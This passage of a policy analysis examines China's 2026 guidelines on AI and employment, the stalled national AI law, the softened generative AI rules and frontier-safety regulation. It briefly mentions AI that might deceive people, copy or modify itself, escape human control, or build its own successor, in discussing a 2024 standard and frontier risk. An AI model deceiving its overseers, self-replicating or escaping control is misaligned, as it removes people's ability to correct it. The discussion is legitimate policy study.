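Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, thinks the Chinese state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously (Michigan Public, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*, 2026). His criticism applies especially to people with little service or low pay, because the worker has to bring the case. Zhou's dispute took more than a year. The recruit in the table would gain at most 10,000 yuan from arbitration, and nothing if the employer had already paid severance and a month's notice.

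## The 2026 State Council guidelines on AI and employment

Courts and arbitrators handle AI layoffs case by case, after workers have lost their jobs. On 23 October 2026 the government published guidelines intended to address the problem earlier. The State Council's General Office (2026), which issues documents on the cabinet's behalf, had dated them a week before and numbered them Document No. 29. Their title, *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见*, translates roughly as "Opinions on Adapting to the Development of AI Technology and Helping Build an Employment-Friendly Mode of Development". Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, describe a shift from responding to layoffs towards shaping how companies use AI.

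The guidelines contain 18 tasks and three new tools: caution about AI in labour-intensive industries, a voluntary buffer period before layoffs, and job-risk assessments when officials review certain AI projects. None of the three gives officials new power to stop a company from replacing people.

### From a promise in January to a text in October

MOHRSS, the labour ministry, promised the document on 27 January 2026, along with a campaign to stabilise, expand and improve employment, according to Geopolitechs. State media commentary was reassuring. In *人工智能越来越强,咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗?*, a commentary on the Global Times's Chinese site, Qiu Chaoyi (2026) told readers that they need not see AI as a monster. Qiu counted the "machines replace people" campaigns among past changes that created jobs without mass unemployment. That may be true of national totals, but Giuntella and colleagues found that workers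 in the cities most exposed to robots became less likely to have a job.

On 17 June the State Council released a five-year plan for the employment-first strategy, as Zou (2026) reported in *China to streamline its employment structure*. Earlier plans were for "employment promotion", and Caixin Global (2026) treats the new title as an upgrade. The plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (State Council, 2026), has 32 measures. The measure on AI mostly repeats the AI Plus programme and the hope that it will create jobs.

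Other measures in the June plan prepared for October. Under the plan, officials should be cautious about policies that clearly shrink employment, treat the number of jobs as an important reference when choosing investment projects, and keep employment steady in labour-intensive industries such as light industry and textiles. The plan's bottom line is to avoid mass unemployment, but it sets no target for jobs or the unemployment rate. Its firmest promise is that at least one person will find work in every household where nobody has a job.

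In July the labour ministry published its own five-year plan. The financial site CFi.CN (2026) reported in *五年计划首弃就业硬指标 AI成就业最大变量* that this was the first five-year plan in at least thirty years without a figure for new urban jobs. The targets a ministry official listed in Xinhua's *就业保持总体稳定 保障水平进一步提升* (2026) support this. The ministry claims 18 quantified indicators, but only 17 of the listed targets have numbers, including 35,000 new postdoctoral researchers a year. The eighteenth must be new urban jobs, which are to stay at "a considerable scale" (相当规模).

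The previous plan, *人力资源和社会保障事业发展“十四五”规划* (MOHRSS, 2021), set a target of more than 50 million new urban jobs for 2021 to 2025, the same as for the previous five years. China added 65.6 million in 2016 to 2020 and 62.4 million in 2021 to 2025, so the target had not been a constraint for a decade. The government still sets an annual target. By the end of September 2026 it had counted 10.52 million new urban jobs, or 87.7% of that year's target, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026).

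Numerical job targets also remain at the local level. Shanghai's labour bureau (2026), in *上海市就业和社会保障“十五五”规划*, promises more than 600,000 new urban jobs a year and marks the target as binding. According to a footnote, the city set its goals with reference to indicators the ministry had assigned to it. The ministry has therefore probably kept numerical job targets for provinces and dropped only the national total. CFi.CN attributes the loss of the national total to uncertainty about AI, industrial restructuring and population. A five-year target is also hard to set when the ministry expects the workforce to shrink by an unknown amount.

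Li Zhong, a vice-minister, announced the AI employment initiative on 10 October. The labour ministry had promised a document in January, and the State Council's General Office eventually issued it. This matters because the labour ministry cannot give orders to other ministries. The AI Plus Opinions still have somewhat higher standing because the State Council issued them in its own name. Under the October guidelines, the labour and planning authorities are to coordinate the work, but the industry ministry, which leads the programme to put AI into factories, has no named role.

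### The eighteen tasks

The document has its own six headings, but the tasks are easier to judge by what they would do.

| Mechanism | Tasks | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Creating jobs | 1–5 | Growth of the AI industry, help for small firms and founders, new occupations, people working alongside machines in factories, farms and services |
| Steering adoption | 6–7 | Slower use of AI where it would displace many people, job-risk assessments |
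| Training | 8–9 | New university and vocational courses, AI training for graduates, migrants and the unemployed |
| Protection | 10–15 | Better job centres, help for displaced workers, labour rights, social insurance, pay |
| Monitoring | 16–18 | Shared data, a special survey, emergency plans |

Only tasks 6 and 7 of the guidelines call for any restraint on AI. The first task is to advance the AI Plus initiative, so the guidelines treat faster adoption mainly as a source of jobs. They call for eastern provinces to build the core AI industry and for central and western provinces to take on related work such as labelling data and assembling smart devices. Qualifying AI companies can get special loans meant to protect and expand employment.

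Relying on data labelling for inland employment is risky. Zhou, whose dismissal came before the Hangzhou court, had a closely related job checking an AI model's answers, and AI took it over within about two years. Device assembly is also the kind of work that robots took over in Dongguan.

Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports, more encouragingly, that new AI-related job postings on the recruitment site Maimai rose 789% between January and July compared with a year earlier. The report does not give the starting number. If postings rose from 1,000 to 8,900, for example, the increase would be tiny beside a target of 12 million new urban jobs.

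The task on income distribution has a similar weakness. Its heading suggests a way to share AI's gains, but its pay measures cover AI staff, senior specialists and skilled workers. These groups are already the most likely to gain from AI, so the task could widen pay gaps while the leadership promises common prosperity.

The wording is soft throughout. The 18 tasks use "encourage" (鼓励) eleven times, never use "must" or "shall", and set no numerical targets or deadlines. Instructions to officials are firmer than those to companies. For example, government departments "are to" arrange support for workers who change jobs, while companies receive guidance and encouragement. Officials are also to press (督促) employers to respect existing rights to pay, rest and safety, and to act against discrimination and fake job advertisements caused by misuse of algorithms. These powers rest on existing law.

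### Slowing AI in labour-intensive industries

Task 6 gives priority to using AI in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In labour-intensive industries, it calls for "steady and cautious" (稳慎) control of the scope, force and pace of AI to minimise the shock to workers. The document does not define scope, force or pace, but they presumably mean which jobs AI takes on, how much of the work it does, and how quickly this happens.

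Of the three, pace matters most for layoffs. Suppose a clothing factory has 1,000 workers, 15% of whom leave every year, and new machines will eventually do the work of 400. If the factory makes the change in one year, 150 people leave voluntarily and it has to dismiss 250. If it takes three years and stops hiring, departures bring the workforce down to about 614, and it has to dismiss only 14. Slowing down therefore avoids nearly all the dismissals. But the factory would normally have hired 150 people a year, and for three years it hires none, so most of the harm falls on people looking for their first factory job.

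The guidelines also do not specify which industries count as labour-intensive. The June plan names light industry and textiles, where robots are the main threat to jobs. Chinese hiring data suggest that office work, such as accounting and customer service, is most exposed to language models. Call centres employ many people and could qualify, but an official who reads the guidelines alongside the June plan will think of garment factories first.

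As in Dongguan, jobs may be hard to fill only because they pay badly, so an official would need to know the local wage to tell whether there is a real labor shortage.

The sentence on caution has no grammatical subject, so it is unclear who should be cautious. Opinions bind ministries and local governments, which can act on the sentence by withholding subsidies, computing vouchers or demonstration projects from a factory that plans to replace most of its staff. Opinions have little influence over a company that pays for its own machines.

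### A buffer period before layoffs

The guidelines encourage companies to "explore" an unemployment buffer period (失业缓冲期), in which a company carrying out a large AI rollout would tell affected workers in advance and help them retrain or move to other work. "Encourage to explore" is about as weak as official Chinese wording gets. The guidelines set no length for the period, no threshold for a large rollout, and no consequence for companies that ignore the idea.

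Labour law already provides for about a month's warning before many dismissals, so a buffer helps workers only if it lasts longer than that.

The cost of a longer buffer depends on when it starts. Suppose a company needs six months to install a system that will replace a clerk earning 5,000 yuan a month. If her manager tells her when the company orders the system, she can look for work for six months on full pay. The company spends nothing extra, because it needs her until the system runs, though it risks losing her early. If she hears on the day the system starts, giving her the same six months costs the company 30,000 yuan. The guidelines could have recommended a rule requiring companies to tell workers as soon as they sign the contract for a system, which would give most of the benefit at little cost.

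The buffer also fits awkwardly with the Beijing and Hangzhou rulings, in which arbitrators and judges rejected a company's choice to adopt AI as a ground for dismissal. The guidelines do not change the Labour Contract Law, so a buffer does not by itself justify an AI layoff. An early warning and a real offer of retraining would help an employer reach a voluntary agreement with the worker, but if the worker refuses, the employer is in much the same legal position as before.

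A voluntary scheme is hard to spread because a company that keeps paying people whose work a machine already does has higher costs than competitors that don't. State-owned firms are the most likely to try it, since they already accept some social duties. According to Stephen G., some regions require at least half of new hires at these firms to be recent graduates.

### Job-risk assessments for AI projects

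The third tool has the strongest wording. When officials review an AI project in the field of market access that may cause a large shock to employment, they are to assess the risk to jobs at the same time. The relevant departments must then arrange help for people who need to change jobs. For other AI projects, officials are to assess the risk "in light of actual conditions", which leaves the decision to them.

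The ministry's 2021 plan already called for stronger assessment of how policies affect employment, and the AI Plus Opinions and the 15th Five-Year Plan repeated the call. The new element is that somebody has to do the assessment at a definite point, the review. Neither the June plan nor the October guidelines mentions a project that changed because of such an assessment.

Market access means official permission to enter a business that the state restricts. A robotaxi company needs a permit before it can carry passengers, so its project would probably qualify. A company that buys software to do its own bookkeeping needs no such permission, nor does a factory that installs a robot arm. Most of the office work for which job advertisements have declined would therefore fall under the discretionary clause. Officials also have to suspect a large shock before anyone assesses whether there is one.

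Even for a robotaxi permit, the result of an assessment depends heavily on its assumptions. Suppose a city considers 1,000 robotaxis, each doing the work of one driver, with one remote operator for every three cars. If all the passengers would otherwise have taken a car with a driver, 1,000 drivers lose their work and the company hires 333 operators, a net loss of 667 jobs. If lower fares attract new passengers and only half the trips would otherwise have gone to existing drivers, 500 drivers lose their work and the net loss is 167 jobs. An assessor who wants the project to go ahead can choose the second assumption without saying anything false. The guidelines set no method and do not require the assessor to be independent or to publish the result.

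After a bad result, the text requires help for workers, but it also does not require local governments to refuse a project, delay it or reduce its fleet. A local government could still use a bad result as a reason to do any of these, which is probably the most useful thing about the tool.

Wei Qijia, a researcher at an information centre under the planning agency, would regulate displacement that is unnecessary and brings no matching benefit to society, according to Yicai Global. Assessors could use this as a test. If a worker produces 40,000 yuan a year and a system does her job for 38,000, the system saves 2,000 a year. While she is out of work, however, society pays for the system and gains no extra output. Each month she is out of work costs about 3,200 yuan, which takes 19 months of savings to recover. If the system costs only 10,000, a month without work costs about 830 yuan, which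 the savings recover in ten days. The first system is close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so" technology. Assessors would need only prices, wages and an estimate of how long people take to find new jobs to apply this test, whereas they would need more than that to judge whether a system replaces or augments workers.

### What became of the earlier proposals

Most of the ideas from advisers and delegates that would have cost companies money are missing.

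| Proposal | Source | In the October guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Grace period of 6–12 months before layoffs | Liu Qingfeng | Softened: voluntary, no set length |
| Special AI unemployment insurance | Liu Qingfeng | Left out; ordinary unemployment insurance applies |
| Monitoring and early-warning system | Liu Qingfeng | Adopted, without his duty on companies to report |
| Limit of 30% on replacing workers in one position | Cited by Lü Guoquan | Softened to general caution in labour-intensive industries |
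| Extra tax of 0.5% to 3% for unemployment benefits | Cited by Lü Guoquan | Left out |
| Part of automation savings for retraining | Cited by Lü Guoquan | Left out |
| Penalties for AI that replaces workers | Cai Fang | Left out; innovation funding to favour job creation |
| Equal pension without contributions | Cai Fang | Left out; gig workers encouraged to join the contributory scheme |
| Adjusting the level of automation in manufacturing | Gong Piming | Softened to the same general caution |

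The practical problem with special insurance for people who lose work to AI is that somebody has to decide why each job disappeared. If AI layoffs brought higher benefits, workers and employers would both gain from blaming AI, even when the real cause was poor sales. Workers with good claims might also not know they had them. Zhou, for example, learned only in arbitration that his employer thought AI could do his job. Ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI was the cause, so the drafters were probably right to choose it.

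But ordinary unemployment insurance covers only its members, to whom the guidelines promise prompt and full payment. The ministry aims to have 255 million members by 2030, a little over a third of the 725 million people now in work, including farmers. The guidelines propose pensions and injury cover for gig workers but make no comparable promise of unemployment benefits.

The tax that Lü cited would raise some money without deterring companies from replacing workers. If a company replaced 30 clerks who each earned 60,000 yuan a year, it would save 1.8 million yuan in annual wages. A 3% tax on that saving would raise 54,000 yuan, or 1,800 for each displaced clerk, about eleven days' pay. The tax would also encourage companies to hide AI's role in job cuts, whereas special insurance would encourage them to exaggerate it.

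A 30% cap would be stricter, but it would affect firms unevenly. A firm with three clerks could not replace any of them, while a firm with 100 could replace 30. If the limit applied afresh each year, the larger firm could be down to 34 clerks after three years. It could also restart the count by moving people into a new job title.

The leadership may not have rejected the omitted proposals. A document of this kind cannot create a tax, and a binding cap or grace period would need a change in the law. The drafters could still have told ministries to study such measures, as they did with other subjects, but did not. The ministry's list of laws to revise by 2030 includes the Social Insurance Law but not the Labour Contract Law, so special insurance has the clearest route to later adoption.

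The guidelines only faintly reflect Cai's wish to distribute AI's gains. In one sentence, the drafters ask officials to make good use of the "dividend" from AI to protect jobs and improve people's lives. The same sentence appeared under AI in the June plan, and in October the drafters moved it to the task on social security. They attached no tax, fund or payment to it.

Public anger could still lead the government to require what the guidelines only encourage. In September 2020, a magazine article about the dangers delivery riders faced caused an outcry. By the following summer, according to Stephen G., the government had told platforms to loosen delivery deadlines and keep riders' earnings above the minimum wage. A similar outcry over graduates who can't find work may be less likely, because their difficulties are much less visible than the riders' accidents were.

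### Who pays, and what officials have to deliver

The guidelines offer no new money for displaced workers. Zhang and Fan's report notes that the buffer period, retraining and income support have no specified funding. For several tasks, officials are to rely on "existing" (现有) resources, and help for displaced workers is to follow existing rules. The June plan lets places "with the conditions" set up a reserve fund for employment risks. Cities that struggle to pay their own staff, which may need such a fund most, will not have one.

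The government's training programme is getting smaller. The ministry has given training a separate chapter in its plan, and Xinhua's *China targets stable employment, enhanced social security in next five years* (2026) reports a target of more than 50 million subsidised places. The previous five-year target was 75 million, and the country provided 97 million places from 2016 to 2020. The new target works out to about 10 million a year, slightly below the 11 million in 2025. The target for migrant workers fell from 30 million places to 17.5 million, but the target for new senior skilled worker certificates rose from 8 million to 14 million.

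The closure of coal mines shows what better-funded support can achieve. In Wuhai, a mining city in Inner Mongolia, the central government sent money to state-owned companies for early retirement and severance. The city attracted chemical plants, and by 2020 they employed more people than the mines. Stephen G. found no reports of petitions by former miners. But the miners worked for a few known employers in one place, while people who lose office jobs to AI are scattered across thousands of firms, and a city cannot easily identify the industry that will hire them.

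Local officials also have firmer orders to spread AI than to protect workers from it. The national adoption targets have dates and percentages, and some places have moved the dates forward. Chongqing's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) calls for a penetration rate above 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national target. The guidelines counter these targets with a duty of caution that cannot be measured.

Shanghai's binding job target is only a partial counterweight because it counts new urban jobs without subtracting jobs lost. The city could meet the target and spread AI quickly while total employment fell. A target for the number of people in work would put more pressure on officials to consider how a project affects jobs.

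### Monitoring, and the first six weeks

The monitoring tasks may prove the most valuable, because Chinese economists have had to rely heavily on job advertisements for data. Officials are to run a special survey of how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates and replaces, and how demand for skills changes. They are also to share data between departments, build regional forecasting models and set up research centres on AI and employment. Liu had wanted companies that use a lot of AI to be required to report how many jobs it replaced. Without that requirement, the survey depends on honest answers from employers who know that AI layoffs are legally risky.

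Shanghai may already have better data, since its plan refers to a system in which the city registers both hirings and departures. If officials matched those records to firms that use AI, they could see whether staff are leaving faster than usual or firms have only stopped hiring.

The guidelines add AI to the existing arrangements for preventing mass unemployment, including emergency plans. Mass layoffs at a large employer would trigger a response, but a slow decline in junior posts across thousands of offices probably would not. The job-advertisement studies suggest that the slow decline is more likely.

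By early December 2026 no province seemed to have published its own version of the guidelines, and no company appeared to have announced a buffer period. The ministry continued earlier work that put no burden on employers. In July it had published a list of approved uses of AI in job services and social security, such as matching people to vacancies, according to Trivium China's *Labor regulator addresses AI's role in HR and social security* (2026). It also recognised 11 more new occupations in 2026 and plans to write or revise more than 200 occupational standards by 2030. Provinces had had only six weeks to respond to the guidelines. Chongqing took nearly four months to turn the AI Plus Opinions into a local plan, and at that speed the first provincial versions would appear around February 2027.

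## The national AI law and safety regulation

The October guidelines gave companies no new legal duties, but a national AI law could. The government put one on its agenda in June 2023, and in early December 2026 the legislature was still waiting for a draft. Over the same period, officials set dated targets for spreading AI. The pursuit of growth seems to have weakened their interest in some kinds of safety but hardly affected their interest in others. Chinese regulators issued some of the world's first binding rules on AI, including one in the middle of the 2023 slump.

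### Three and a half years on the agenda

The State Council's legislative plan for 2023 included a draft AI law, according to Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023). Such drafts go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most Chinese laws. That September the Standing Committee published its own plan, which runs to 2028. NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature, counted 79 top-priority bills named in the plan, none of them an AI law. A closing paragraph included the "healthy development" of AI among the areas where unlisted bills could get the same priority. The two previous legislatures got through only about 75% of the bills named in their plans.

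| Date | Plan | Position of the AI law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | State Council, 2023 | Among drafts in preparation |
| September 2023 | Standing Committee, to 2028 | Priority area without a named bill |
| May 2024 | State Council, 2024 | Among drafts in preparation |
| May 2025 | State Council, 2025 | Absent from both lists (16 drafts to submit, 25 in preparation) |
| April 2026 | Standing Committee, 2026 | Preparatory project, below 34 bills due for review |
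| May 2026 | State Council, 2026 | Mentioned in the preface, absent from both lists (14 to submit, 28 in preparation) |

According to National Law Review, the draft AI law held the same place in the State Council's legislative plan in 2024 as in 2023. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that it had not moved up since. The annex to the State Council's 2025 plan suggests that it had moved down, because the list of drafts in preparation no longer included it. The draft is also missing from the 2026 plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. The preface includes a promise to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI, but no ministry is assigned to draft it. The Standing Committee's plan, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), puts AI in one clause with taxation, farm support and online abuse. The responsible bodies are to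 do the research and drafting, and legislators will review the results as circumstances allow.

Officials' promises became firmer during 2026, although the law's place on the lists did not change. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported that the justice minister, He Rong, promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation. On 31 July an NDRC spokesman said the commission would speed up the AI Law, the technology site IT之家 reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's high-technology department, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation and on safety standards for AI's whole life cycle. Caixin, reporting Wang's remarks, noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI. None of these officials gave a date.

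The delay is in drafting the AI law, since the legislature can act quickly. A law against cross-border corruption had its first reading at the August session (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Legislators adopted it 73 days later at the November session, where they also ratified the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Even with the usual three readings, an AI law submitted in early 2027 could pass that year.

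Slow drafting is also common in China. The Antarctica law that legislators adopted at the same November session had a finished draft by October 2022, four years earlier. The AI law's three and a half years on the agenda are therefore weak evidence of reluctance. How officials treated a rule they did issue is better evidence.

### The generative AI rules before and after July 2023

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, came out in July and took effect on 15 August.

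| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products that serve the public, with no stated exemption | Exempts research and internal use that does not reach the public |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that the data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
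| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Remove it, correct the model and report it, with no deadline |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Profiles of users | Provider may not build them from what users type | No such ban |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No fines of its own |

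Some of these changes fixed a rule that nobody could have obeyed. The April draft would have made every false answer a violation, and a chatbot that answers a million questions a day with 99.9% accuracy still gives 1,000 false answers. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the duty a potentially insurmountable hurdle. Replacing it with a duty to make an effort reduced safety only slightly.

The other changes are harder to explain that way, because a company can obey a ban on profiling its users and can pay a fine. Dropping these provisions reduced providers' costs and risks. The exemption for internal use removed a possible burden on every firm that wanted AI for its own accounts or call centre, the kind of adoption the government later set out to promote.

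According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing softer wording, while technology companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, local governments were short of money, and youth unemployment was very high. The CAC had written the draft alone but issued the final measures with six other bodies, including the NDRC and the ministries for industry and science. The final measures added articles supporting chips, computing power and shared data, and a principle of giving development and security equal weight.

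The agencies kept the core political requirements, so providers must still uphold "core socialist values", exclude content that could undermine the state, and take responsibility for what their models produce. Pressure for growth therefore made the rules less burdensome for companies without changing their main purpose.

### What binds companies now

China has no single AI law like the European Union's AI Act. The law firm HSF Kramer describes a mixture of national plans, rules for particular applications, technical standards and older laws, such as those on data protection. How strict these requirements are depends on what officials mean by safety. They may mean control of content and social stability, protection of workers and consumers, or frontier AI safety, which means preventing severe harm from the most capable systems, including loss of human control over them.

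Content rules are the strictest. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot has to assess its own security and file its algorithm with the CAC. Officials review these filings against a technical standard from February 2024, which requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. When the model is tested on a sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and at most 5% of those it ought to answer, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses everything sensitive. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound. These rules add to companies' costs but also create jobs, including the checking job that Zhou lost in Hangzhou.

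Workers and consumers have some protection, but it is less complete. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see on an app or which courier gets an order, bar excessive price discrimination and protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The rules also require platforms to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Singer and Sheehan report that platforms added this option, but that many other provisions, such as a duty to transmit "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. These rules do not protect a bookkeeper whose employer installs an AI system. The 2023 measures do not cover that system either, because it does not serve the public, so she has to rely on the Labour Contract Law.

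None of these rules requires a developer to test whether its most capable model could escape human control or help someone make a weapon. The 2024 standard does tell developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI helping with malware or with biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for these risks, whereas it specifies the number of questions for testing content.

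The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Business Standard's *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* summarised the draft, which supported research and infrastructure and called for better ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety oversight. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, calls the article a solid legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI. It is a basis for later rules, because it commits the state to supporting research and strengthening monitoring but places no duties on companies.

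The *AI Safety Governance Framework* goes furthest in addressing frontier risk. The national committee for cybersecurity standards published it in September 2024 and revised it a year later, adding a principle of preventing loss of control. It covers misuse of models for weapons and recommends that developers keep AI under human control. The framework is advisory, so developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

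The 15th Five-Year Plan is addressed to officials rather than AI developers. Its chapter on regulating AI, whose title EUCLERA translates as "Building of a Healthy and Well-Organized Development Ecosystem", is in the part of the plan on digital growth. Much of the plan's text on AI and security is about using AI for security. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) quotes a passage on deepening the use of AI in early warning, command and immediate response.

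Senior Chinese leaders do pay attention to frontier risk. In February 2026 Premier Li Qiang held a cabinet study session on AI and called for large-scale commercial use together with better laws and ethical guidelines. According to the State Council, Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave the briefing. In 2025 his laboratory had helped write a voluntary framework for managing frontier risks. By December 2026 this concern had not yet led to a duty on companies.

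### Where regulators moved early

China began regulating AI before the technology had matured, which shows that growth does not always come first. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar media, followed in January 2023, and the CAC had completed them before ChatGPT was released. China's measures on generative AI took effect about a year before the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024.

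Officials feared losing control of what people read and watch. Singer and Sheehan explain that recommendation algorithms threatened to replace officially approved top stories with whatever each user liked. In the same years the government was willing to accept large economic losses for control. It wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group at the last minute.

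The economy was strong during much of that campaign, growing by 8.4% in 2021, so the government could tolerate any harm to growth. The generative AI measures are a better test of whether controls last in a weak economy, because they came in the slump of 2023. Officials loosened much of the text but kept the main political requirements. The government evidently keeps control of content even when the economy is weak, at least when companies need only make a filing, run a set of tests and assign some staff to check answers.

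The rules protecting workers from algorithmic scheduling also followed a visible problem, the delivery riders' accidents that had caused a public outcry. China has had no comparable incident involving frontier AI, so a regulatory system that responds to visible problems is unlikely to act early on loss-of-control risks.

### Growth, rivalry or a taste for narrow rules

The missing law and the softened measures have three possible explanations. Officials may fear that strict rules would reduce output and employment, or they may fear falling behind the United States. Or they may prefer narrow rules, which they can revise quickly, to one large statute.

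Zhi argues for narrow rules in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026), an interview that China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) excerpted in English. He says that AI raises different problems in hospitals than in cars, and that a law covering both would be reduced to general principles. He wants lawmakers to regulate urgent matters first, let courts and cities experiment, and write the general law once they understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how existing rules work. Waiting to understand how AI develops could postpone that law indefinitely, since AI may keep changing faster than lawmakers can study it.

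In 2023 the economy was weak, ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, American controls on advanced chips were new, and regulators were still learning. All three explanations predict a soft rule and no general law under these conditions, so the events of that year cannot distinguish between them.

The period since early 2025 is a better test of the role of rivalry with the United States. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that put China close to the technical frontier, while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan point out that technological confidence and economic growth had moved together since 2017 and now moved in opposite directions. If fear of the United States had been holding the law back, growing confidence should have let it move forward. Instead, the draft dropped off the State Council's list in May 2025, about four months after DeepSeek's release. This is only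 weak evidence against rivalry as the main cause, because Chinese developers were still short of advanced chips, and officials may have read DeepSeek's success as a reason to leave a working policy alone.

The boom years help to distinguish the effect of economic growth from that of a preference for narrow rules. In 2021 regulators were strict and confident, the economy was growing, and AI had been on the legislature's list of possible subjects for legislation since its previous five-year plan. Regulators still wrote separate rules for algorithmic recommendations and deepfakes, which favours Zhi's account. But the legislature also passed broad laws on data security and personal information that year, so Chinese lawmakers are not averse to large technology statutes when the economy is strong. It also adopted an environmental code in March 2026, when the economy was weak, though much of the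 code consolidates existing law.

The preference for narrow rules probably explains the missing statute best, because it fits both the boom and the slump. But the 2023 measures were already narrow and quick to write and revise, so this preference does not explain why they became softer. Growth explains that better, and it also explains which narrow rules come first. Xinhua reported that on 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published a draft of twelve measures to supply AI with data. They would remove obstacles to the lawful use of data in training, encourage firms to pay for data, and call for controls on the risks of AI output.

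Narrow rules can be slow too. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses self-driving cars as an example of local pilots growing into national standards. Shenzhen's rules for these cars took effect in August 2022. Four years later, in August 2026, the national legislature first reviewed a road safety bill with a chapter on them.

Rivalry between agencies may matter as well. A general law has to settle who supervises AI, while a narrow rule needs only one lead regulator. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry and science ministries all have claims to that role, and in 2023 a team of CASS scholars proposed a new national AI office above the existing arrangements. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a discussion of that proposal by specialists on Chinese technology policy, contrasts the slow progress of the law with the speed of the generative AI rules. A dispute over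 powers would explain the contrast even if no one opposed safety, but such disputes rarely become public, so the evidence for one is thin.

Cities are meanwhile writing their own AI laws. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine Outlook, presents these laws as trials for national safety rules. The trials are biased toward lenient rules, because the cities also compete for AI companies. Chongqing, for example, plans to more than double its number of AI companies by 2030, so it has little reason to test strict rules that national drafters could learn from.

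### What a law would contain

Even a finished law might do little for frontier safety. In May 2026 a vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, listed the AI legislation among measures to promote technological innovation, according to the Global Times's Chinese site. Zhi wants a law that puts encouraging innovation first, with tolerance for honest mistakes and "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms can test products under relaxed rules. His priorities for the next three to five years are the supply of data and computing power, stronger legal force for algorithm filing, clear liability and a Chinese role in global governance. Dai Xin of Peking University, interviewed alongside Zhi, would set safety red lines and allow trial and error within them, but neither scholar lists tests for dangerous capabilities.

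Moving algorithm filing from ministry rules into a statute would still matter, because a statute can carry heavier penalties. Wang Ruomeng's safety standards for the whole life cycle could also reach further than the present rules, which apply when a service opens to the public. If the standards became binding and covered training, a developer would have to meet them during training, even for a model it never released.

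MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reported that Wang Hongyu, a senior legislative official, indicated in April 2026 that drafters would tailor their approach as new risks appeared. Frontier risks could enter the law that way. A useful test of any draft will be whether it gives developers of the most capable models a duty that the 2024 standard only mentions. There is little to judge by yet, as Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of the draft in the legislative committees' reports for 2025.

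### Jobs as a reason to slow AI down

Concern about jobs might lead to binding AI rules, which concern about frontier risk has not. Officials regard mass unemployment as a threat to stability, and such threats have most reliably led to binding rules. Advisers can already make this argument in public, as Shan Zhiguang did when he warned of social unrest. The 2024 version of the safety framework lists AI's disruption of traditional industries and employment among the risks to social order. The October guidelines are a small step in this direction, recommending caution in labour-intensive industries and job-risk assessments for some projects.

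Regulators would find it harder to act on jobs than on content. When a chatbot gives a forbidden answer, they can see it and easily tell which company is responsible. If thousands of offices each hire one fewer graduate, nobody has broken a rule and no single company is to blame. A rule that slowed AI enough to help those graduates would also reduce growth far more than a filing requirement does.

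If officials slowed AI adoption to protect jobs, frontier risk would fall much less than adoption. The danger of a very capable model depends mainly on what it can do, who has access to it and how well its developer controls it. Keeping it out of garment factories changes none of these. The risk is greatest in work that employs few people. If Moonshot AI's models took over all the work of building its next model, only a few hundred jobs would be lost, but a specialist in frontier safety would consider it one of the most worrying developments possible.

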